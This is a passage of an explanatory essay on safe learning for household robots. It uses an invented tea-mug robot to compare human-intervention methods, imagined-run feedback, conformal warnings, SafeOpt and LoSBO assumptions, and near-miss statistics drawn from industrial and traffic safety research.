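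The person must also be able to step in just before the harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that could still be avoided at the last moment. Once a robot is moving too fast to stop without spilling, it is too late to step in. Events in a real hallway also can't be slowed down to give the person more time. If the person needs 0.8 seconds to react, a robot driving at 0.7 m/s travels another 56 cm.

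Later methods tried to make better use of the person's time. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes work by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier learns from people to detect unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several successors. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience.

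In most of these systems, a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* presents a program that learns, together with the robot, when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### Questions about imagined runs

People can also judge a dangerous movement without the robot making it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method in which a user judges imagined behaviour. A model first learns from recorded movements how the surroundings respond to each action, and the program uses it to generate short imagined runs. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The robot then uses these predictions to plan its real movements.

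ReQueST asks about four kinds of run:

- runs on which the networks disagree most, because the answers are likely to change their predictions
- runs that the networks rate highest, so that the user can correct a mistaken idea of good behaviour before the robot acts on it
- runs that they rate lowest, so that the training data contain enough unsafe examples
- runs that differ most from those the user has already labelled

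For each kind, the program searches for the run τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

where J scores how useful the question is, p(τ) is the probability of the run according to the model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. With a high λ, the program asks about things that could plausibly happen. With λ at zero, it may ask about anything, including a robot that suddenly appears on the other side of the room. In the mug example, one question could show the robot swinging the tea over a toddler's head. The user answers "unsafe", and no real tea has moved.

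Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a task in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training the agent started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely went near it, but in the test it started close to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods could get feedback only on places the agent had visited, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of the test runs.

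The result shows that a program can learn to avoid a place it has never visited. But Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that free questions would succeed and realistic ones would fail, and they used a program that knew all the right answers in place of a user. In a car-racing video game, by contrast, strictly realistic questions worked best.

Before the first question, the program needs recorded movements to build its model. Reddy and colleagues collected these through random movement, which may lead into unsafe states. They argue that the same model can serve many later tasks, so the risk is worth taking once. They also suggest using safe human demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

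In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz and colleagues (2022) followed the suggestion about demonstrations by training the model on recordings of people moving safely. Human contractors provided the feedback. The agent had to collect objects in a simulated three-dimensional world, and it behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

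The main objection to imagined runs is that they are only as good as the model that generates them. A model trained only on level floors won't predict the jolt from the loose board, so the user will see a smooth drive down the hallway and rate it as good. A model trained only on safe demonstrations has no data on spills, so its prediction of how far the tea would splash is a guess.

The objection is much weaker when the user can recognise the danger without knowing how the run would end. For example, a user can reject a picture of a hot mug above a child even if the simulation of the tea is inaccurate. Imagined runs therefore seem well suited to learning what people would never allow, while measured gaps seem well suited to learning how fast the robot can go before the tea reaches the rim.

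### Asking for help before an irreversible act

Saunders and colleagues suggested that the person supervising a learning program could take breaks while it stays in familiar situations. But the program that decides when to call the person back must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied this problem mathematically. Their agent asks a mentor for help, and for a robot that mentor could be a resident or a remote operator.

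Their measure of success is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding it at step t, the agent should maximize the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Multiplying a robot's chances of avoiding catastrophe on each errand gives a stricter measure of safety than averaging them. A robot with a 99.9% chance on every errand has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 errands without a catastrophe.

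They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of all situations, however long it has been learning, or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn it in a world without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its results approach the mentor's. Roughly, it acts alone only where the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation. The later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this result to tasks in which actions affect later situations, including worlds with traps that the agent can never leave.

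These theorems give the idea a solid basis, but they describe long-run behavior and guarantee little about a robot's first week in a home. They also assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts, so before the mug robot leaves the kitchen with the tea, it should ask whether it may try a higher speed today.

The robot still can't tell the hallway with the loose floorboard from the level one where the mentor approved the higher speed, so it doesn't ask. A resident who knows about the board has to mention it unprompted.

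### Learning from 25 unsafe states

People in a household will answer a robot's questions or press its stop button only a limited number of times. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* shows how much a robot can learn from a few warnings. The paper uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold by ranking past cases. Here the threshold determines how close the robot may come to states that were unsafe before.

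In the main test, a simulated four-rotor drone had to fly across a room with obstacles that its controller had no information about. It crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers collected 25 crashes and stored the drone's position, orientation and velocity at the end of each. The simulator detected these crashes, but the method works the same way with states that a person has flagged.

For each of the 25 states, the method finds the distance to the most similar of the other 24. It sorts the 25 distances and takes the k-th smallest as the warning radius r, with

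k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

where N is the number of unsafe states and ε is the permitted share of missed warnings. With 25 states and an ε of 10%, k is 24. The system raises a warning whenever the drone comes within r of any stored state.

If the next unsafe state comes from the same source as the others, its distance to its nearest neighbour is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of these distances, so the researchers can calculate how often a threshold will be too small. With 25 states, the lowest such rate (ε) they can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. They also compared each state with safe flights, which reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

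The warnings then triggered the backup controller described earlier whenever the drone's planned path entered the suspicious region. Out of 50 new flights, 14% ended in a collision. Treating the region as an obstacle instead gave a collision rate of 32%. A safety critic trained on the same small data set gave 50%, hardly better than the original controller, though such critics normally train on several hundred failures.

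The theorem limits how often warnings are missed, but it does not cover what the drone does after a warning or how often it collides. Of the flights that would become unsafe under the original controller, at most 10% should pass without any warning, averaged over the data sets that the researchers might have collected. Since 52% of the flights became unsafe, this is at most 5.2% of all flights. The measured collision rate of 14% is nearly three times as high, so in some flights the drone probably received a warning but failed to get back to safety. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the collision rate came close to ε times the original crash rate, but the proof does not guarantee this.

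The proof also does not cover how early a warning comes. A warning counts as a success even if it sounds in the same state in which the drone hits the obstacle. The researchers suggest storing the state from a few moments before each failure, so that the system learns to react earlier. For the tea, this could be the state half a second before the spill.

The guarantee weakens further when conditions change. If 10% of future failures come from a source that the data do not include, the bound on missed warnings can rise from 5% to about 23%. In one test, the researchers collected crashes only from flights that started on one side of the room. As more of the new flights started on the other side, the system missed many more crashes. When a quarter of the collected flights had started on that other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of where the new flights started. A few examples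 of each kind of danger may therefore be more useful than many examples of one kind.

To test human warnings, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights through a model of a real room and stopped 52 of them, for reasons such as the drone flying too low over a table or trying to pass through a ladder. The team then made 30 real flights with the modified controller. The drone flew higher over the table and avoided the ladder, which it had flown through in simulations of the old controller. These flights show that judgements about simulated runs can change how a real machine moves, but they are too few to establish an accident rate.

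### Late, early and unrelated stops

All these methods assume that a person's warning is related to danger, but in a home it often won't be. Someone looking at a phone may stop the robot too late, a nervous grandparent may stop it too early, and someone else may stop it because the doorbell rang.

If a person stops the robot too late, the robot learns that everything it did before the stop was acceptable. Moving the label back by half a second helps if people are late by a fairly constant amount, but not if they sometimes miss the danger altogether. Even attentive people overlook things. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the expert had trouble telling whether the robot was touching furniture from the robot's and the person's own cameras. No camera showed the robot's whole body, and a light touch left no visible trace.

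Early stops make the robot slow, and they can also keep it from collecting evidence that they were unnecessary. If the grandparent stops every run above 0.3 m/s, the robot never records a gap at 0.4 m/s. The gaps it does record can still help it interpret a stop. If there were 19 mm to spare and nobody nearby, the tea probably wasn't the reason. The robot still shouldn't ignore that stop, because the grandparent may have seen a child behind the sofa.

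When there are few examples, even two unrelated stops can make the robot far too cautious. With 25 stored states and an ε of 10%, the warning radius is the second-largest of the 25 distances. One stop in an unusual place has the largest distance and leaves the radius almost unchanged. If two such stops are far from each other and from all the rest, they have the two largest distances, so the radius becomes very large and the robot warns of danger nearly everywhere. The guarantee still holds because it limits only missed dangers, not false alarms.

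Some methods require less skill from the person. According to *UniIntervene++*, a method called RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty and doesn't assume that the correction was close to ideal. A resident then has to stop the robot at a sensible moment but doesn't need to know how to steer it. If the resident stopped the robot only because the doorbell rang, the penalty would teach it to avoid something that wasn't dangerous.

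People may also disagree about what is safe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* recommends building a separate warning region for each person and checking how well it covers the states that the other person flagged. If the regions agree, the robot can pool the data. Otherwise, it can keep both regions and slow down whenever either one triggers a warning, which respects both people's limits but makes tasks take longer.

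Saunders and colleagues proposed collecting explanations along with the labels. A simple household version could offer three buttons after each stop, "spill", "too close" and "something else". If someone stopped the robot because the doorbell rang, tapping "something else" would keep that stop out of the safety data. The robot would still stop whenever someone told it to.

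## Whether the guarantees hold on real robots

SafeOpt certifies speeds that the robot has never tried, so its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the tea behaves at those speeds. In the invented mug example, SafeOpt used a gap of 12 mm at 0.5 m/s to certify every speed up to 0.74 m/s, because an engineer had assumed that the gap shrinks by at most 50 mm for each 1 m/s increase in speed.

Suppose the engineer was wrong, and beyond 0.5 m/s the gap shrinks by 150 mm per m/s because the wheels begin to hit the tile joints in time with the sloshing. The remaining 12 mm would be used up after a further increase of 12/150 = 0.08 m/s, so the tea would spill at 0.58 m/s. The next trial in the example was at 0.7 m/s, where the margin would be −18 mm.

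This does not show in the data. Between 0.2 and 0.5 m/s, the gap shrank from 20 to 12 mm, or about 27 mm per m/s, which is well below the assumed limit of 50. With the correct limit of 150, the same algorithm would have taken smaller steps, certifying 0.33 m/s first, then 0.44, 0.53 and finally 0.58 m/s, and would have found the edge without a spill. The proof and the program are both sound, but the robot spills the tea because the assumed limit is wrong.

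### Who could check the assumptions

SafeOpt's guarantee rests on seven assumptions, and somebody has to vouch for each of them before the first trial:

| Assumption | What it means for the mug | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | No tea spills at a crawl | An installer, with cold water on every route |
| Correct kernel | Margins at neighbouring speeds are as closely related as the model says | The manufacturer, for typical homes but hardly for this one |
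| Known norm bound | The margin curve is no more complicated than the limit B | Probably nobody at present |
| Known Lipschitz constant | The gap never shrinks faster than 50 mm per m/s | Engineers, through physics, simulation or tests on similar floors |
| Well-behaved noise | Errors in the gap readings average zero and have a known limit | The manufacturer, in a laboratory without steam or bad light |
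| Unchanging environment | The mug, the floor and the residents stay the same | The residents, if they know that it matters |
| Measurable constraint | A sensor can read the gap | The designer |

GoSafe's theorem needs these too, as well as a complete measurement of the state.

The norm bound is the strangest item in the table. A kernel defines a family of functions, each of which is a sum of bumps with the kernel's shape:

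f(x) = α₁·k(x, x₁) + α₂·k(x, x₂) + …

The *norm* of f is the square root of the sum of αᵢ·αⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of bumps, including each bump paired with itself. If the kernel's bump has height 1, a function with a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Adding a second bump of height 4 far from the first raises the norm to 5. The same margin curve can have a different norm under another kernel.

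An engineer may know a great deal about the mug, the floor and the wheels and still be unable to turn any of it into an upper limit on this number. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that provides such a limit. Some give only lower limits, and calculating those requires exact function values, which nobody has. Others treat the norm as a kind of energy that grows when the function oscillates quickly, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, likewise tell control engineers that established engineering knowledge does not currently give a reliable bound.

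B directly affects how cautious the method is. If the true norm is 10, the theorem requires a margin of more than ten standard deviations instead of the usual two or three.

### What a wrong bound does

Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this discrepancy matters. They generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with a norm of exactly 10, and placed the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so that some values of the setting were unsafe. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run and fresh noise each time.

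| Version | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, 2 standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
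| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

(A performance of 100% is the best possible setting, and 0% is a setting exactly at the safety threshold.)

The 28.62% comes from the worst of the 100 functions, so it is not typical. But a household can't know in advance which kind of function it has, and even the average of 3.95% would mean at least one violation in about 40 out of 1,000 homes. The correct bound eliminated the violations but left almost a third of the runs stuck at the start. Doubling the bound as a precaution left more than two thirds stuck. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can say what a generous bound would be without knowing the rough size of the norm.

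A wrong kernel can also cause violations. SafeOpt again tried unsafe settings when the length scale, the distance over which the model expects values to stay similar, was set to four times its true value.

The researchers used artificial functions in all of these experiments because they needed to know the true norm. The experiments show that the usual shortcut can fail under mild-looking conditions, but they don't measure how often it fails on a mug or a robot arm, where the functions may be smoother.

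### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

The last row of the table is the critics' own proposal, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It leaves the norm and the kernel out of the safety rule. After a trial at speed x with a measured gap y, the robot certifies every speed x′ for which

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0,

where E is the largest possible error of a reading. Suppose the camera reads 14 mm at 0.5 m/s and is never wrong by more than 2 mm. The true gap is then at least 12 mm. It can't close within 12/50 = 0.24 m/s if L is right, so the certificate runs to 0.74 m/s. That is the whole proof. It holds for every run, not just with probability 1 − δ.

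The Gaussian process only chooses which certified speed to try next, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't make the robot spill tea. For the same reason, engineers can adjust the number of standard deviations freely. Fiedler and colleagues also built a variant that doesn't need a grid of candidate settings. Each measurement certifies a ball of settings around the one tested, and the program searches inside these balls, so it can handle more than a few adjustable numbers.

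LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's second guarantee, a proof that the search will find the best reachable setting. Its inventors suspect that it explores badly in some unusual cases, although they encountered none. LoSBO can also raise false alarms. If the true gap is 1 mm and the camera errs by 2 mm, the reading is −1 mm, and the robot may make an emergency stop although nothing spilled. The inventors suggest subtracting twice the noise limit to avoid this. In the example, the certificate would then end at 0.70 m/s.

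However, LoSBO would not have kept the tea in the mug. With an L of 50, it certifies 0.74 m/s, just as SafeOpt does, and the tea spills at 0.58 m/s. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from each test function and added 10%, so the absence of violations follows from the proof. That result does not show how often engineers would get L right.

Still, people can argue sensibly about L. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is good enough. Stenger and colleagues also suggest simulation, or a study of how sensitive the system is to its settings, but warn that finding an upper limit is not trivial.

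The robot can't simply measure L as it goes along, because it would need trials in places it has yet to certify, and those are often the steepest. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system in which every step multiplies a deviation by a number a. If a is 0.9999, a deviation of 1 mm shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre after 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows to about 22 metres in the same number of steps and keeps growing without limit. Measurements taken only where a is below 1 would give an engineer a poor idea of how sharply the behaviour changes above 1.

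### Estimating the norm bound from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but try to estimate it instead of guessing. Before each trial, their program generates 1,000 functions that match the robot's measurements to within the noise and vary at random elsewhere. It sorts the functions' norms, discards a limited number of the largest, and uses the largest that remains as the bound. With the paper's settings, it may discard nearly 80. A neural network supplies a second estimate, and the program never sets the bound below it.

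The guarantee depends on a new assumption that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The real margin curve therefore has to be a typical member of the generated family. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so their random functions amount to a prior belief about it. If almost none of the 1,000 random curves drops suddenly between two tested speeds, the estimated bound will be too low for the home with the loose floorboard.

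The guarantees also allow a large chance of error. The paper's settings allow a 10% chance that the estimated bound is too low, and the usual failure probability δ is 1%. The theorem therefore allows about an 11% chance (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) that a learning run contains a violation. Even that figure holds only with 99% confidence, because the random functions might be an unlucky sample. A stricter setting raises the bound and slows exploration.

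The results were better than the theorem requires. The estimate fell below the true norm for two of 200 artificial functions, though these came from a generator much like the one for the random functions. The team then disturbed six simulated tasks, for example with wind, so that the starting policy was safe but no longer ideal, and tuned up to eight numbers in each. Their method never violated the safety constraint. SafeOpt often did when given a low guess for the norm, which in one task meant crashing a lunar lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early.

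Part of the improvement came from computing separate bounds for small regions around the settings already tried, so a steep drop in a distant region no longer restricts exploration everywhere. On a real Furuta pendulum, the type of machine GoSafe's inventors also used, the method tuned two numbers in 30 iterations without a violation.

### Constraints that nobody can observe

Some things a household cares about are harder to measure than the tea's gap. Suppose a grandparent accepts faster deliveries only if they feel nearly as comfortable as the old slow ones. The grandparent can rate the delivery that happened, say from 0 to 10, but not the slow one that would have happened instead.

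Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, deal with constraints of this kind. Their main example is a clinical trial in which a new drug must not do much worse than the standard one, although each patient takes only one of them. The constraint is

Y_new − U_old + ω ≥ 0,

where Y_new is the observed result, ω is the tolerated loss, and U_old is a cautious upper limit on what the old treatment would have achieved.

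To find U_old, the program splits data from the old treatment into two parts. It trains a predictor on the first part and records its errors on the second. It then uses those errors to add a margin to each prediction, so that the true result exceeds U_old in at most a fraction ε of cases. If the predicted comfort of the slow run is 7.2, U_old might be 8. With a tolerance of 1, a fast run rated 7 just passes, because 7 − 8 + 1 = 0.

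The program will miss some bad runs because the limit was too low, so it has to aim for fewer violations than the user permits. If the permitted rate is α and the chance that the limit is too low is ε, the target is (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α at 5% and ε at 1%, the target is about 4%. If the program estimates four quantities, each with a 1% chance of error, the target drops to about 1%, and the program will often fall back on the old treatment.

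This is a weaker guarantee than SafeOpt's. The method limits the share of trials with a violation, and it adjusts its caution according to how many violations have occurred so far. With a 5% limit, five in a hundred deliveries may be too unpleasant for the grandparent. That may be tolerable for discomfort but not for burns, and Avery and colleagues stress that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses. They tested the method on simulated chemical reactions, film ratings and artificial data. The violation rate stayed below the limit, but none of the tests involved a robot.

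### When the home changes

SafeOpt's safe set can grow but never shrink, and LoSBO's can't shrink either. If the robot certifies 0.7 m/s as safe on carpet in March and the residents lay tiles in April, it will still treat 0.7 m/s as safe.

A contextual model can help if the robot measures the change and has learned its effect, as with the fuller mug. Researchers have also combined safe optimization with models that give old data less weight over time. Stenger and colleagues list one such study on a quadrotor.

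Avery and colleagues treat sudden changes and gradual drift separately. After a sudden change, their program pauses, recalculates how much weight to give each old data point, and then resumes. When conditions drift, it gives older data less weight and uses the old treatment in every other trial to keep its comparison data up to date. A robot whose wheels are slowly wearing down would therefore make every second delivery at the old speed, which is a considerable drawback if the household wants hotter tea.

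Both remedies assume that the program detects the change at once and weights the old data correctly. A camera can detect that the sofa has moved, but probably not that a floorboard has come loose. Residents could press a button after any change to the floor or furniture to send the robot back to its initial safe set, but they would have to notice the change and remember to press the button.

Changes among the residents can alter the constraint as well as the robot's behaviour. A distance that was ample when the baby lay in a cot may be far too small once the child can walk. The old measurements of the robot's path can all still be correct even though the limit it compares them with is out of date.

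### What defenders of the guarantees can reply

Every learning method needs assumptions, and a proof at least makes them explicit, as Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) argue in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*. Their method learns how a randomly disturbed system moves, and it accepts a trial only if the system will probably stay safe and end somewhere from which it can start again. They state that they need one control known to be safe, one known to allow a reset, and smooth dynamics. Stating the reset assumption is useful because some tasks can't be reset at every stage. They note that operators can often restart a chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. Similarly, a robot that has poured a cup of tea can't undo the pour.

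Brogat-Motte and colleagues disagree with Fiedler and colleagues about the norm. They consider it reasonable to derive the bound from what is known about the system's regularity, and where that fails they recommend a cautious overestimate, which slows exploration. The experiments with B at 20 suggest that an overestimate may prevent exploration entirely. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' own test was a simulation with two-dimensional movement, so it can't settle whether engineers would find a usable bound for a physical robot.

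Written assumptions let an outsider find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. An inspector could test the figure of 50 mm per m/s with cold water in a plastic mug and find that it fails on a tiled floor. Outsiders can check definitions too. Brogat-Motte and colleagues measure a control's safety as the probability that the robot is in the safe region at the moment when that probability is lowest. If a different 1% of runs spill at each of ten moments, the control is rated 99% safe even though one run in ten spills.

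Defenders also argue from experience. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies in which researchers tuned controllers on hardware. They report that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization fix the number of standard deviations at a constant such as 2 or 3 (a general observation, not a count over the 110). They judge that this often invalidates the theorem but may still give useful "cautious" behaviour. The quadrotor, GoSafe's pendulum and the Panda arm all completed their experiments safely with such constants. Experimenters also tend to choose short length scales, which make the model expect rapid changes and so partly compensate for using too few standard deviations.

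Stenger and colleagues cite a study of autonomous racing in which Wischnewski and co-workers reported safety violations because the settings of the Gaussian process were wrong. Many later studies fixed these settings in advance instead of letting the program adjust them during the search. But Stenger and colleagues point out that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

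The successes also come from few learning runs. The Panda arm had only three. A method that violates its constraint in 3.95% of learning runs, as SafeOpt did with 2 standard deviations on the artificial functions, would still complete three runs without a violation 89% of the time. So the hardware experiments without violations don't contradict the critics' simulations. Fiedler and colleagues add that if researchers first find a good constant by trial and error, those trials are part of the method too. A household robot can't find the constant this way, because even its first unsafe trial counts as a safety failure.

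The evidence suggests that careful expansion can make violations rare on robots that specialists have set up, but it doesn't show that δ is the actual risk in a home.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

In a useful test, researchers would fix the kernel, the bounds and the number of standard deviations before the first trial and leave them unchanged afterwards. Robots would learn to carry cold water through many furnished test flats, and the researchers would count the learning runs with at least one spill. If the stated δ is 1%, they would need about 300 learning runs without a spill to support that figure with 95% confidence. At 20 trials per run, that is 6,000 trips with a mug of water, which is too many for a household but feasible for a manufacturer.

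The flats would have to differ in the ways that homes do. Some should have tiles, worn carpet or a loose board that the robot's engineers don't know about, and the researchers should change the flooring in some flats halfway through. If spills stayed below 1% even there, the defenders would have a strong case for their cautious constants. If spills clustered in the flats with loose boards or new floors, using a larger number of standard deviations might hide the problem for a while, but the certificates would still need information about the floor.

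Researchers could also test the assumptions one at a time. Using cold water in an empty flat, they could deliberately drive the robot well past the limit and measure how fast the gap shrinks on each floor. If the steepest slope in a hundred flats were 60 mm per m/s, an L of 150 would be defensible for similar floors, but an L of 50 would be too low for at least one of the flats tested.

Results from different studies are currently hard to compare. Stenger and colleagues found no standard set of benchmark problems for tuning controllers, and 26 of the 110 studies used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors. They have started a small collection of shared test problems that others can add to.

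## Whether near-misses predict accidents

Researchers can safely count spills in test flats by using cold water, but they would have to estimate the risk of scalding a child from milder events, such as runs in which the tea came close to the rim. The estimate is only useful if near-misses and accidents are closely related. For almost a century, safety researchers have argued about whether they are, mainly with data from factories, mines, railways and roads.

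### Heinrich's triangle

The argument began with H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mainly in the insurance industry. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. He also claimed that all 330 have the same cause. If that is true, a company can prevent major injuries by removing the causes of harmless accidents, which are much easier to study because they are more common.

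Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich used "major" for any injury reported to an insurer or to the state compensation authorities, and "minor" for scratches and bruises that needed only first aid. Most of his major injuries were not even fractures, so we cannot tell from the ratio how often people die.

Nobody can check the ratio either, because Heinrich's data are lost. He also changed his wording without explanation. The second edition describes the 330 accidents as similar rather than as having the same cause, and the third adds that they involve the same person. Manuele tests the ratio with the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth floor. According to the ratio, the worker would have 10 chances in 11 of escaping unhurt.

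Later researchers found other ratios. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) cites a study of 1.75 million accident reports that found 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious injury. It also cites German data that suggest 70,000 near-accidents for every death. The ratio evidently depends on the work, so a household robot can't use one measured in a factory.

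### Whether minor and serious accidents share causes

Wright argues that both sides have confused the ratio of harmless to serious accidents with the claim that the two kinds have the same causes. The two kinds could share causes whatever the ratio, and a stable ratio would not prove that they do.

The fifth edition of Heinrich's book (1980, with Petersen and Roos) rejected the idea that frequent and severe injuries have the same causes. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. These figures are a good reason not to pool all kinds of accident, but they don't show that a harmless electric shock and a fatal one have different causes.

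Manuele's evidence comes from American insurance claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims became less frequent, but those over $50,000 declined only about a fifth as much as those under $2,000. A company that concentrates on its most common accidents may therefore do little to prevent the worst ones.

Several studies have compared causes directly. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* (Salminen, Saari and colleagues, 1992) examined 99 serious accidents in Finland, 20 of them fatal, and found that the fatal accidents differed from the others in type and contributing factors. Wright objects that the study did not test which factors differed, and that its "serious" group included events that could have been serious but were not.

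Wright's own test used 240 incidents from one British railway company, divided into injuries and deaths, damage, and near-misses. The incidents yielded 750 causes of 21 kinds. Only knowledge-based errors, training and procedures differed significantly in frequency between the groups. Wright calls this qualified support for the idea that near-misses and accidents share causes. However, there were on average only about 12 causes of each kind in each group, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences. Some near-misses also came from voluntary reports by staff, who may notice different causes from those a formal inquiry finds.

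The largest of these studies, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. It tested whether incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next, but did not examine causes. Each additional incident without an injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a death, or 2% higher after adjusting for hours worked and other injuries. Each permanently disabling injury was associated with 6.6 times the odds before these adjustments and 1.37 times after them.

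This is good evidence that near-misses carry some information about deaths, since the link remained after the adjustments. But the incidents without injuries included roof falls, gas explosions and fires that burned for more than half an hour, which are much more serious than a household robot brushing against a curtain. The result also doesn't show that preventing one such incident would prevent deaths, because a badly run mine may have more of both.

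The safety researcher Andrew Hale has proposed a narrower claim that fits this evidence better. According to Wright's account, he expects common causes only when the near-miss could have developed into the serious accident. At a Dutch chemical plant, he found that almost all injuries that kept people off work happened during activities such as walking or using the stairs. Counting those injuries would not help much in estimating the risk of a chemical leak. Similarly, counting how often a robot scrapes the skirting board may not help much in estimating the risk that it will spill hot tea.

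It can be hard to tell which near-misses could have killed someone. Railway staff who rated their own reports judged that a third of the incidents could have been fatal. Wright suggests that some staff may have exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, or imagined everything going wrong at once.

### Estimating crashes from close calls

Traffic researchers avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how close each near-miss came to a crash. They call a near-miss between road users a conflict, and often measure it by the *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

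Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme results. It allows researchers to estimate how often the time to collision will reach zero even if they have never seen it happen. They choose a warning level, keep only the conflicts beyond it, and fit a curve to the amounts by which those conflicts exceed the level. This curve is usually a generalized Pareto distribution, under which the chance that an excess is larger than y is

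(1 + ξ·y/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/s), the exponential distribution. If ξ is positive, extreme values are more common than that. If it is negative, no excess can ever be larger than s/|ξ|. To predict the number of crashes, researchers multiply the expected number of conflicts by the chance that a conflict goes all the way to zero.

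*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this method to conflicts generated in a traffic simulator. It cites earlier work in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models, which need past crash records to relate conflicts to crashes. That is encouraging for robots, because a new robot has no accident record. The more accurate predictions may still have been far from the real number of crashes, though.

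Conflicts can be a misleading guide to which kinds of crash are common. Wright describes a 1991 study in which Brown observed 665 conflicts at one location in three days and compared them with the 378 crashes recorded there over the previous five years. If those three days were typical, there were about 1,000 conflicts for every crash. However, 142 of the crashes, more than a third, happened during left turns, and the observers saw very few left-turn conflicts. Anyone who had used the conflicts to decide what to fix would have overlooked those crashes.

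Brown compared simple counts and did not fit a curve, so the study does not test extreme value theory. But a curve fitted to all the conflicts together would have had the same problem, since hardly any of its data would have come from left turns.

### Fifty trips close to the rim

The same method works for the mug. In this invented example, the robot makes 1,000 trips at one speed, and in 50 of them the tea comes within 10 mm of the rim. The excess is how far the tea rose above the level 10 mm below the rim, so a trip that left a gap of 7 mm has an excess of 3 mm. The tea spills if the excess reaches 10 mm.

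Suppose the excesses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm. The chance of a spill on any trip is then

0.05 × exp(−10/2) = 0.05 × exp(−5) ≈ 0.00034,

or about 3 spills in 10,000 trips. If the mean is 3 mm, the answer is about 18 in 10,000. At ten trips a day, the household would have a spill about every ten months in the first case and about every eight weeks in the second. A difference of 1 mm in the average near-miss makes the risk five times as high.

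Fifty near-misses also give only a rough estimate of the mean. If their average is 2 mm, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.7 mm, which corresponds to anything from less than 1 to about 12 spills in 10,000 trips.

The choice of curve matters just as much. All four curves in this table fit the same two facts, 50 near-misses in 1,000 trips and a mean excess of 2 mm:

| Assumed shape of the tail | Spills in 10,000 trips |
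|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.25, s = 2.5 mm) | 0 |
| Bell curve | 1 |
| Exponential (ξ = 0, s = 2 mm) | 3 |
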